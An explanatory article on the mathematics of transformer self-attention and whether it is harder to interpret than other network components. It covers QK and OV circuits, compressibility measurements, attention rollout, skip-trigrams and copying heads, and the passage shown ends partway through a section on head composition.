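# Is Self-Attention Inherently Harder to Interpret? What Makes a Neural Network Analytically Traceable

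## What self-attention computes and what it means to trace a network

Self-attention is an operation that neural networks use to process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. A vector, or list of numbers, represents each item in the sequence, and self-attention updates every vector with a weighted sum of transformed vectors from other positions. The network computes the weights from the vectors, so the weights change with the input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation network built around this operation. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now use the same design.

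Most earlier sequence models were recurrent. They read a text in order and carried one fixed-length vector from each position to the next. Everything the model might use later had to fit into that vector, a limit that *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes as an information bottleneck. Self-attention removes the bottleneck by giving each position direct access to the others, but this requires computing a separate weight for every pair of positions.

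Interpretability research studies what trained networks have learned and how they reach their outputs. Its mechanistic branch examines the network's weights and internal vectors. Vaswani and colleagues expected attention to help with this, since anyone can view the attention weights as a table. Some later writers have argued that attention is what makes transformers opaque. Judging between these views requires knowing what self-attention computes and what would count as explaining it.

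### One attention head, step by step

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. An attention head is one independent copy of the attention operation. It has a query matrix, a key matrix, a value matrix and an output matrix. These matrices are tables of numbers that transform vectors, and training sets the numbers.

This example uses the three tokens "the cat sat" and a made-up head that works on vectors of two numbers. The vectors are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". The head's query matrix turns any vector (a, b) into (0, a + b), its value matrix swaps the two numbers, and its key and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. The head updates "sat" as follows.

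The head multiplies the vector for "sat" by the query matrix to get the query (0, 2). It also computes a key for each token. To measure how well the query matches each key, it takes their dot product, multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. This gives 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "sat". The head then divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query, here √2, to get the attention scores 0, 2.83 and 1.41. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make training stall.

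The softmax function then converts the scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1, 16.9 and 4.1, and divides each result by the sum of all three.

| Token | Vector | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.045 |
| cat | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2.83 | 0.768 |
| sat | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.187 |

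The weights always add up to one. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and sums the results, which gives (1.72, 0.23). Most of this sum comes from "cat". The output matrix changes nothing in this example, so the head adds the sum directly to the old vector for "sat", and the new vector is (2.72, 1.23).

The head does the same for the other two tokens in parallel. In a model that predicts the next token, a position cannot use later positions, so the head sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. "The" can therefore attend only to itself, while "cat" puts 0.056 on "the" and 0.944 on itself. The attention pattern is the full table of weights, with one row for each token. The whole calculation before the output matrix is applied is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices of the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the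 length of a query.

If we replace "the" with "black", whose vector is (1, 2), the new token's key matches the query for "sat" exactly as well as the key for "cat" does. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so the weight that "sat" puts on "cat" falls from 0.768 to 0.446, even though neither token's vector has changed.

### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel. The original model used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. In the usual description, the layer joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is algebraically the same as applying a separate output matrix to each head's result and adding up the products. Heads in the same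 layer therefore contribute independently, so a researcher can study each contribution by itself.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to produce intermediate numbers called neurons, 2,048 per layer in the original transformer. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to 512 numbers. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP layer handles each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

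Attention and MLP layers each add their output to the vector already at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps known as normalisation, the stream after any number of layers equals the token's initial vector h₀ plus the outputs of all attention and MLP layers so far. One can therefore split a final vector exactly into contributions from named parts of the network. These contributions still depend on one another, because a head in the fifth layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that the first four layers have changed.

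### What training fixes and what each input changes

After training, the matrices are fixed, but the attention pattern changes with the text. In the example above, the rule "swap the two numbers" is a fixed part of the head, while the weight of 0.768 is specific to one sentence.

In the original transformer, the half that reads the source text has six layers of eight heads, and the four matrices of all 48 heads hold about 6.3 million numbers. A text of 1,000 tokens gives each head a pattern with a million entries, so a single pass produces 48 million attention weights, and another text of that length produces 48 million different ones. Explaining the patterns therefore means explaining new data for every text, whereas the matrices stay the same. The query and key matrices act only through their product, as do the value and output matrices, so two fixed matrices describe each head, the QK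 circuit (where it attends) and the OV circuit (what it copies).

Elhage and colleagues imagine running a transformer that has attention layers but no MLP layers, recording its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, meaning that each token's contribution is computed through fixed multiplications and the contributions are added together. The model's nonlinearity therefore comes from how it computes the attention patterns.

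### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who disagree about whether attention is interpretable are often making different kinds of claims. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning. He distinguished between understanding a whole model at once, understanding each of its parts, and giving explanations after the fact that don't show how the model works. A similar distinction is useful for attention.

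The most modest claim, that one can explain a single output, has strong evidence behind it. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) extended the freezing idea to complete language models, including their MLP layers. He held the softmax weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of the MLP layers at their values for one particular prompt, then computed the matrices that connect each input vector to the output. For models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the matrices reproduced the prediction with a relative error of about one in a million. Their structure was also readable. For a prompt about a bridge out of Marin, their main input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and their main output directions to plausible next words. But the matrices are different for every prompt, and they stop matching the model as soon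 as the input moves away from the one that produced them.

A stronger claim is that one can describe a component's job over all inputs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work had studied this head because it helps track the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the same head also links the pieces of long words and the two halves of a year such as 1776. Researchers call a head polysemantic when it does several unrelated things. The earlier account was correct for the line-width task but did not cover the head's other jobs.

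The most demanding claim is that one can summarise the whole network briefly and know how wrong the summary might be. Zhang (2025) has this sense in mind when he calls attention mathematically non-traceable in *Attention Is Not What You Need*. He accepts that one can visualise individual attention maps but denies that anyone can combine them into a coherent picture of the model. Golden's result concerns one output at a time, so it does not answer Zhang's argument about the whole model, and Zhang's argument gives no reason to doubt explanations of single outputs.

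### Analytic traceability

In the third sense, a network is analytically traceable to the degree that a description derived from its weights, and much shorter than them, predicts its behaviour on all inputs within a known error. The description must come from the weights because a summary fitted to observed outputs may fail on inputs nobody tried. It must also cover all inputs, which excludes Golden's matrices.

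Shorter proofs of a model's accuracy tend to give weaker guarantees. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this tradeoff on a very small case in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained one-head transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and confirmed the true accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used some knowledge of the models' structure took 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed at least 95% for the same models. A proof sixteen times shorter than that guaranteed only 70%.

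The clearest case of a traceable network is one that only multiplies by matrices. Applying W₁ and then W₂ is the same as applying the single matrix W₂W₁, and any number of layers can be combined this way. Twelve layers with 512 × 512 matrices contain about 3.1 million weights, and one matrix of 262,144 numbers replaces them without any error. Often that matrix can be approximated with far fewer numbers. The singular value decomposition finds independent directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along them. Keeping the ten strongest takes about 10,000 numbers, and the error for any input is at most the eleventh stretching factor times the input's length. If all the directions are about equally strong, no such approximation is accurate, which one can also calculate from the stretching factors.

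A network can be traceable in this sense even if its description is hard for a person to understand, because the definition concerns only what one can derive and bound. Lipton observed that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent to a human reader than a compact neural network.

A purely linear network gains nothing from its depth because its matrices collapse into one, so designers put nonlinear steps between them to prevent this. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two numbers, x and y, and has two layers of three ReLU neurons. Suppose x is positive and y is larger than x. The first layer computes x, y and −y, and ReLU turns −y into zero. The second layer computes y − x, y and zero, and the output subtracts the second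 value from the first, which leaves −x. For other inputs, different neurons output zero and the network's output is 0 or −y. Of the 64 possible on-off combinations of the six neurons, seven occur, and they produce three linear formulas.

A ReLU network is always a patchwork of this kind, with a simple formula on every patch. The difficulty is the number of patches, which Stargalla and colleagues proved is intractable to count in general, even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one patch is intractable (NP-hard). This in effect means deciding whether the network is more than a single linear formula. These are worst-case theorems, and a particular trained network may be regular enough to avoid this difficulty.

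None of those networks contains attention. Attention is nonlinear even without the softmax, because a head multiplies a query by a key and the result by a value. Its output therefore contains products of three input vectors, and a second such layer produces products of nine. The softmax adds exponentials and a division. But MLP layers already prevent the simple collapse, so the claim that attention is especially opaque needs support beyond its nonlinearity.

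### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most practical work on transformers looks for better units in which to describe what the network does, instead of trying to summarize the weights exactly. The usual candidate is the feature, a direction in the network's internal vectors that represents something a person can name, such as a language or a country. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of its direction with the residual stream. They test whether the network uses the feature by adding or removing some of that direction and observing whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

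Single neurons would be more convenient to analyze, but many of them are polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one of them is present at strength 1, reading either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, and it means that each neuron helps represent several features. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

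A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to undo superposition. Its first half turns a model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero number. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list. Each number and its direction form a feature, which researchers name after reading the passages on which it is active. These features are often far easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not unique. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. Some features also have gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S can be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature is active instead.

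A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but doesn't show how the network produced it. A transcoder does this for MLP layers. Like the autoencoder, it uses a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, so each feature has one input direction and one output direction. A researcher can then trace a chain of features across MLP layers, which is very hard to do with the original neurons.

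### Four views of the difficulty

Zhang holds that attention generates too many weights, across too many heads and layers, for any small set of quantities to describe their combined effect. Elhage and colleagues start from the fixed matrices, which already give an exact description of the computation in small attention-only models. The remaining task is to summarise those matrices. Luger and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of the attention head, which acts on many directions at once, combines two circuits, may do several unrelated jobs, and has no counterpart yet to the transcoder. A fourth view is that any operation that mixes positions according to their content would be as hard to trace. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) supports this view by rewriting the selective state-space model, a rival design that carries a fixed-size state from one position to the next,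 as a set of attention matrices that depend on the input.

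## The case that attention resists any compact description

Zhang's argument starts from what he calls tensor lifting. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. Attention "lifts" a sequence by taking one vector per token and producing a weight for every pair of tokens, in every head of every layer. Zhang thinks this gives attention its power and also makes a whole transformer so hard to describe with a small set of invariants.

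An invariant is a quantity that stays fixed while something else changes. When a pendulum swings without friction, its position and speed vary but its total energy doesn't. A network that only multiplies by matrices has invariants because its stretching factors are the same for every input. Zhang doesn't specify what would change while an invariant of attention stays fixed. Some of his suggestions concern quantities that stay stable from one layer to the next, which could help a researcher follow one text through the network. Predicting what the network does on all inputs would require quantities that stay fixed across texts.

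### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises and a conclusion in two parts.

1. Each head turns a sequence of L vectors into an L × L table of weights. This is a mathematical fact, which follows from the definition of attention.
2. The table is fine-grained, meaning that its entries can form a vast range of patterns depending on the input. A theorem supports this for sparse patterns.
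3. The tables are hard to compress into a few numbers. This is an empirical claim, and measurements support only part of it.
4. Each layer computes its tables from vectors that earlier tables have already mixed. This is a fact about how transformers work.
5. Therefore no small set of invariants describes what all the tables do together. This is a conjecture.
6. Since the trouble starts with the tables, it comes from the choice of attention as the operation, and not only from the model's size or depth. This is also a conjecture.

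Zhang does not prove that a small set of invariants cannot exist. A proof would have to specify which quantities count, how many are allowed and how much error is acceptable, then show that every set within those limits fails. Explicit invariants do exist for a simplified case. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) derives equations that constrain a single attention layer without softmax. The last step of the argument also holds only if some other operation, in a network of similar size, depth and ability, allows a shorter description.

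*Spectral Generative Flow Models* (2026), a proposal to replace attention with a process modelled on physics, shares Zhang's diagnosis. It links the explicit computation of pairwise dependencies to "limited theoretical interpretability".

### Counting the weights

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model whose smallest version has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and takes up to 1,024 tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so for a text of the maximum length each head computes 1 + 2 + … + 1,024 = 524,800 weights, and the 144 heads together compute about 75.6 million. A text half as long produces about a quarter as many, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length.

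These weights are less independent than the count suggests. A GPT-2 head computes its whole table from 1,024 queries and 1,024 keys of 64 numbers each, a total of 131,072 numbers, which is a quarter of the number of weights. The tokens and the model's fixed parameters determine every table in every layer. A large table can also be easy to understand if it follows a simple rule, as the multiplication table for the numbers up to 1,000 does with its million entries.

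### How freely the patterns vary

The better argument for opacity is that the tables of attention weights can vary so much. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves that a single attention head with fixed matrices can approximate any sparse attention pattern, meaning one with only a few nonzero weights in each row and column, given the right input vectors. The result also covers heads that attend only to earlier positions, as in GPT-2.

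In the simplest case, each token should attend to exactly one other token. Each token gets a random key, and a query that points the same way as its target's key. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products are close to zero. The score is therefore high for the target and low for every other token, and the softmax turns that difference into a weight close to one on the target. Each token's input vector stores both its query and its key, so the head's matrices only have to compare the query part of one vector with the key part of another. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so squaring the length only about doubles that number.

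The theorem is limited evidence about real models because it allows any input vectors, including ones that no text would produce, and its constants are large. If each of 1,024 tokens should attend to one other, with every unwanted weight below a tenth of the wanted one, the guarantee requires at least about 4,750 dimensions per head, whereas GPT-2 has 64. Fewer dimensions may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

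A more awkward point for Zhang is that the query and key matrices in the proof contain only zeros and ones in a simple arrangement, so a sentence or two can describe them completely. The head still produces an enormous variety of patterns because its input varies. A head with very flexible patterns can therefore have a very short description, and the reply from fixed weights builds on this.

### How far the tables compress

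In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) measured the compressibility of attention in five language models, using 256-token passages from five books. For each head, Lee took the table of attention scores and subtracted the average of each row, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. Lee then used a singular value decomposition to count the independent directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the table, and ran the same analysis on the head's fixed QK matrix. The numbers below are for the median head.

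| Model | Directions available per head | Needed for the fixed QK matrix | Needed for the scores on one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The scores on any one text compress very well, but the fixed matrix compresses poorly. Capturing 90% takes 49 of the 64 directions in a GPT-2 head, not far below the 58 it would take if all the directions were equally strong.

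Attention scores are easier to compress accurately than attention patterns, because the softmax exaggerates errors in the highest scores. When Lee kept 10 directions, the median head put 15% to 23% of its attention on the wrong tokens, depending on the model. With 20 directions, the range was about 9% to 15%.

Lee concludes that the useful directions change with every context, so no fixed compression can serve all texts. If so, Zhang is wrong about single tables but right about the full collection of tables that a head can produce. The two sets of measurements don't quite establish Lee's conclusion, because a matrix can be equally strong in all directions while the vectors that reach it stay within the same few directions on every text. Ruling that out would require comparing the directions found on different texts.

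### Why seeing every map gives no summary

Attention maps are easy to display, but inspecting all of them is not enough to understand a transformer. A map shows which positions a head reads from, and after the first layer a position no longer holds information about only its own token. Suppose "cat" puts 0.9 of its attention on "black" in the first layer, and "sat" puts 0.8 of its attention on "cat" in the second. The second map shows "sat" attending to "cat", but much of the information "sat" gets from that position may have come from "black".

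In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argued that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, adds that the weights grow more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens.

One remedy, which Abnar and Zuidema called attention rollout, is to average the heads in each layer and multiply the resulting tables from layer to layer. In the example, the route from "black" through "cat" to "sat" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rollout matched other measures of a token's importance better than raw attention did. However, it treats each weight as an amount of information and leaves out what the head copies. If two heads have identical maps and opposite OV circuits, their outputs cancel exactly, but rollout still assigns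 strong attention.

Keeping the heads separate avoids that mistake but leaves a huge number of routes to trace. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, information can pass through any of 12 heads or skip attention altogether. That gives 13¹² routes, about 23 trillion, even without counting the MLP layers. Most of them may contribute almost nothing, but the attention maps don't show which ones matter.

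*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) exactly rewrites a transformer's whole computation on one input, including its attention maps, MLP layers and normalisation, as a single linear operator. For every pair of positions, this operator contains a matrix that links each number in the input vector at one position to each number in the output vector at the other. With L tokens and vectors of D numbers, the operator has L²D² entries. For GPT-2 small on a full-length text, this is about 618 billion entries, roughly half of which are zero because no token can attend to later ones. The operator is therefore thousands of times larger than the attention maps it combines.

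Atad and colleagues acknowledge that such an object is often hard to interpret, so they also reduce each matrix to one number, which gives a table the size of an ordinary attention map. In tests on an image model and on BERT, an older language model that reads in both directions, these tables identified influential parts of the input better than eight earlier methods of combining maps. The results were less clear for models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2.

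Like Golden's matrices, the operator describes a single input, but an average of several operators sometimes works on new inputs. Atad and colleagues averaged the operators from three examples of a relation, such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace, and applied the average to words outside those examples. For most relations, it reproduced the answers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, more often than an earlier linear method did. For the relation between occupations and ages, it did about as well as guessing. Some summaries therefore extend beyond one text, at least within a narrow family of sentences, but writing them down still takes a very large table.

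### Replacing the table with planes

Zhang proposes an alternative, the Grassmann layer, that never computes an L × L table. It is named after the Grassmannian, a space in which each point stands for a plane (or another flat subspace) through the origin. The layer works in four steps.

1. A matrix reduces each token's vector to r numbers. In one experiment, on pairs of sentences, Zhang used r = 64.
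2. The layer pairs tokens that lie a fixed distance apart. His six-layer language models used distances such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 positions. The two reduced vectors, u and v, define a plane unless they lie on the same line.
3. For each pair of coordinates i < j, the layer computes the determinant p_ij = u_i v_j − u_j v_i. There are r(r − 1)/2 of these numbers, which mathematicians call the Plücker coordinates of the plane.
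4. The layer converts these coordinates back into features for the token, and a learned gate controls how much of them to mix into the token's old vector.

A plane in three dimensions needs only three coordinates. Take u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (0, 1, 3). Then

- p₁₂ = 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1
- p₁₃ = 1 × 3 − 2 × 0 = 3
- p₂₃ = 0 × 3 − 2 × 1 = −2

so the plane's coordinates are (1, 3, −2). Now replace u with u + v = (1, 1, 5), which lies in the same plane. The coordinates are again (1, 3, −2). Doubling u instead gives (2, 6, −4), where every number has doubled and the ratios are the same. The ratios between Plücker coordinates are therefore invariant in a precise sense. They stay fixed when one describes the same plane with a different pair of vectors.

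In four or more dimensions, the coordinates must satisfy certain equations. In four dimensions, each plane has six coordinates, which satisfy p₁₂p₃₄ − p₁₃p₂₄ + p₁₄p₂₃ = 0. Zhang hopes that researchers can treat the coordinates of a trained model as "explanatory invariants". There are finitely many of them, they satisfy known equations, and researchers can compare them across layers and study them with geometry. He expects this to be more manageable than a collection of attention tables, though he grants that it wouldn't make interpretability trivial.

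The equations can't help much in summarizing a trained network, because they hold for every plane. A network with random weights satisfies them as exactly as a trained one, so they contain no information about what the network has learned. The coordinates do depend on training, but they also change with every text, just as attention weights do. There are also many of them. With r = 64 and six distances, a single layer would compute about 12.3 million coordinates for a text of 1,024 tokens, compared with 6.3 million attention weights in one layer of GPT-2 small. The number of coordinates grows in proportion to the text's length, which is an advantage on long texts but doesn't make them a summary.

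Quantities computed from many planes at once would be better candidates. Zhang suggests an average direction for the planes in a sequence, curvature-like measures, and measures of how stable a subspace is from layer to layer. If any of these took similar values across many texts and predicted the model's output, it would be the kind of invariant he argues attention lacks. He computes none of them, and his experiments instead measure how well the model predicts. He reports an error measure 10–15% worse than a transformer's, while a replication by alphaXiv (2026), *Attention Is Not All You Need*, found a gap of 45%. He leaves to future work whether Plücker coordinates correspond to the model's behaviour or to patterns that people can understand.

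## The case that a head's fixed weights already describe it

Zhang counts attention patterns, which change with every text. Elhage and colleagues start instead from the fixed weight matrices that produce these patterns. If the matrices determine every pattern a head can produce, they already describe the head completely, and the remaining work is to make that description readable.

### Two matrices determine a head

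Write x_j for the vector at position j, A_ij for the weight that position i puts on position j, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the head's query, key, value and output matrices. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately, so the head's output at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The value and output matrices appear only as the product W_OV = W_O W_V. The scores simplify in the same way. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j, which equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so only the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K matters. (W_QK can absorb the division by √d.) For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write

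h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x).

The symbol ⊗ means that the two matrices act on different sides of the data. A mixes positions, while W_OV transforms the vector at each position. Which positions a head attends to is therefore a separate question from what it copies from them.

For example, suppose a language has only three words, "the", "cat" and "dog", and a one-head model of it ignores word order except that it can't look ahead. The model predicts the next word by giving every word a score, called a logit. Each word always has the same vector, so W_QK gives one attention score for each pair of words, and W_OV gives the amount that each attended word adds to each logit. The three middle columns of the table below show e raised to the attention score, so an attention weight is an entry divided by the sum of the entries for the words present.

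| Word | Looking at "the" | Looking at "cat" | Looking at "dog" | When attended, adds to "the" | Adds to "cat" | Adds to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| dog | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In "the cat the", the last word has entries 1, 8 and 1, which add up to 10, so its weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In "the dog the", its entries are 1, 3 and 1, so its weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The middle word puts 0.75 of its attention on "the" in the first sentence and 0.8 in the second. The head adds 4 to the logit for "cat" and 0.8 to the logit for "dog" in the first sentence, and 0.6 and 3 in the second. The patterns and predictions differ between the two sentences, but they all come from the same 18 numbers. Those numbers also determine all 500,500 weights in the pattern for a 1,000-word text.

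### Reading a one-layer model from its weights

A real model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the same approach works if it has one attention layer and no MLP layer. Such a model turns each token into a vector with an embedding matrix W_E, applies its heads, and turns the resulting vectors into logits with an unembedding matrix W_U. Leaving normalisation aside, the whole model is a product of three factors:

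logits = W_U (identity + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) W_E t,

where t stands for the tokens and h runs over the heads. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the bracket, a step they call path expansion:

logits = W_U W_E t + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t.

Each term now follows one path from input tokens to output logits. The path through W_U W_E skips the heads, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one. It captures word-pair statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term belongs to a single head and involves three tokens: the current token, an earlier token it attends to, and a possible next token whose logit the earlier one raises or lowers. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for example, "in" attends back to "keep", and the head raises the logit of "mind".

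Both tables for a head are calculated directly from the weights. The table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E contains a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the table W_U W_OV W_E contains the effect of each attended token on each possible next token. A search for large entries found many recognisable skip-trigrams. For instance, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, one head predicts "nes" after "K", as in "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams arise from how the model splits text, since "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

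The two tables also predict mistakes. One table determines where a head attends and the other determines what it copies, so the head's effect is the product of a function of the earlier and current tokens and a function of the earlier and next tokens. Neither function depends on both the current and next tokens. Suppose "in" puts 0.6 of its attention on "keep", "at" puts 0.4 on it, and attending to "keep" adds 5 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Then the head adds 3 to each logit after "keep … in" and 2 to each after "keep … at". A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

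Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their models, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy. Additional heads can help, since each has its own tables. But as *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out, this simple solution no longer works once more skip-trigrams share an earlier token than there are heads. The prediction supports the fixed-weight view because it concerns the model's behaviour on texts that nobody has run through it.

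### Tokens compete for attention

Scanning the tables for large entries can still mislead. The forum post *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* gives a counterexample with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Knowing only the first letter, or only the second, leaves T and F equally likely.

Independent skip-trigrams can't solve this. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F when the current letter is Q. Correct predictions require a + c and b + d to be positive, and a + d and b + c to be negative. But the first two sums add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two, so that total would have to be both positive and negative. A constant preference attached to Q doesn't remove the contradiction.

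Two attention heads can solve it, because softmax lets one token draw attention away from the others. One head attends almost entirely to B whenever B is present, and attending to B has no effect on its output. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D and predicts T or F accordingly. The other head works the same way, except that A is the blocking letter and the predictions are swapped. The first head's entry for C is the same in every string, but it affects the output only when B is absent.

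The four strings are a two-bit version of parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that a single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however long its vectors and however precise its arithmetic. The layer's decision is a sum of k fractions, one per head, and every term in a numerator or denominator depends on at most one bit. Over a common denominator, the numerator is a sum of products of k such terms. Parity depends on all k + 1 bits, but each product depends on at most k of them, so the products cancel out when one compares the odd strings with the even ones.

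Chris Olah, a co-author of the framework, replied to the post by saying that he thinks of skip-trigrams as competing for attention, much as one protein can block another from binding. He added that he hadn't realised competition could produce this behaviour, and that he and his colleagues had not meant to claim that skip-trigrams act independently.

They still disagree about what it takes to understand a parameter. According to the post, a reader should be able to tell what a parameter does without studying the other parameters or the training data. Olah worries more about explanations that fit familiar text and fail elsewhere, so he prefers to work from the weights. The post's example is a hypothetical head that suggests related nouns in news articles and switches itself off in computer code by attending to Python keywords. Someone who read only its noun entries would miss that it switches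 off in code. The table that scores the nouns also scores the Python keywords, so the example doesn't show that the fixed description is incomplete, only that a list of its largest entries is an unreliable summary. According to the post, informal tests on trained models found that word pairs and skip-trigrams described them "somewhat but not excellently".

### Testing whether a head copies

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of a head's two tables has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues also looked for ways to summarise them. Most heads in their one-layer models seemed to use much of their capacity for copying, which means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. They tested for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the matrix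 reverses the direction.

In the three-word example, "cat" and "dog" each add 5 to their own logit and 1 to the other's. The equal combination (1, 1) becomes (6, 6), and the difference (1, −1) becomes (4, −4), so two of the eigenvalues are 6 and 4. The third, from "the", is 0. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. If "cat" and "dog" instead each added 1 to their own logit and 5 to the other's, the first two eigenvalues would be 6 and −4.

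Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes condenses the result into a single number, which is 1 for the copying head and 0.2 for the swapping head. A random matrix scores near zero, since it has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The calculation takes little compute. Because all the information passes through 64 dimensions, the nonzero eigenvalues of the huge table are the same as those of a 64 × 64 matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the models were clearly copying, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they read the tables.

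The eigenvalue test for copying can fail. Suppose attending to "cat" adds −1 to "cat" and 3 to "dog", while attending to "dog" adds −2 to "cat" and 4 to "dog". The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, which gives a perfect copying score, yet attending to "cat" makes "cat" less likely. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the tokens' effects on themselves, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that some heads in somewhat larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of particular words, which makes it less clear what should count as copying.

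### When one head feeds another

Heads in a second attention layer read a residual stream that the first layer has changed. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to whether a head uses an earlier head's output in its values, its queries or its keys.

Composition through values is the simplest kind and creates two-step routes like the one from "black" through "cat" to "sat". The combined step has its own attention pattern, A^{h₂}A^{h₁}, and its own copying matrix, W_OV^{h₂}W_OV^{h₁}, so it works like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

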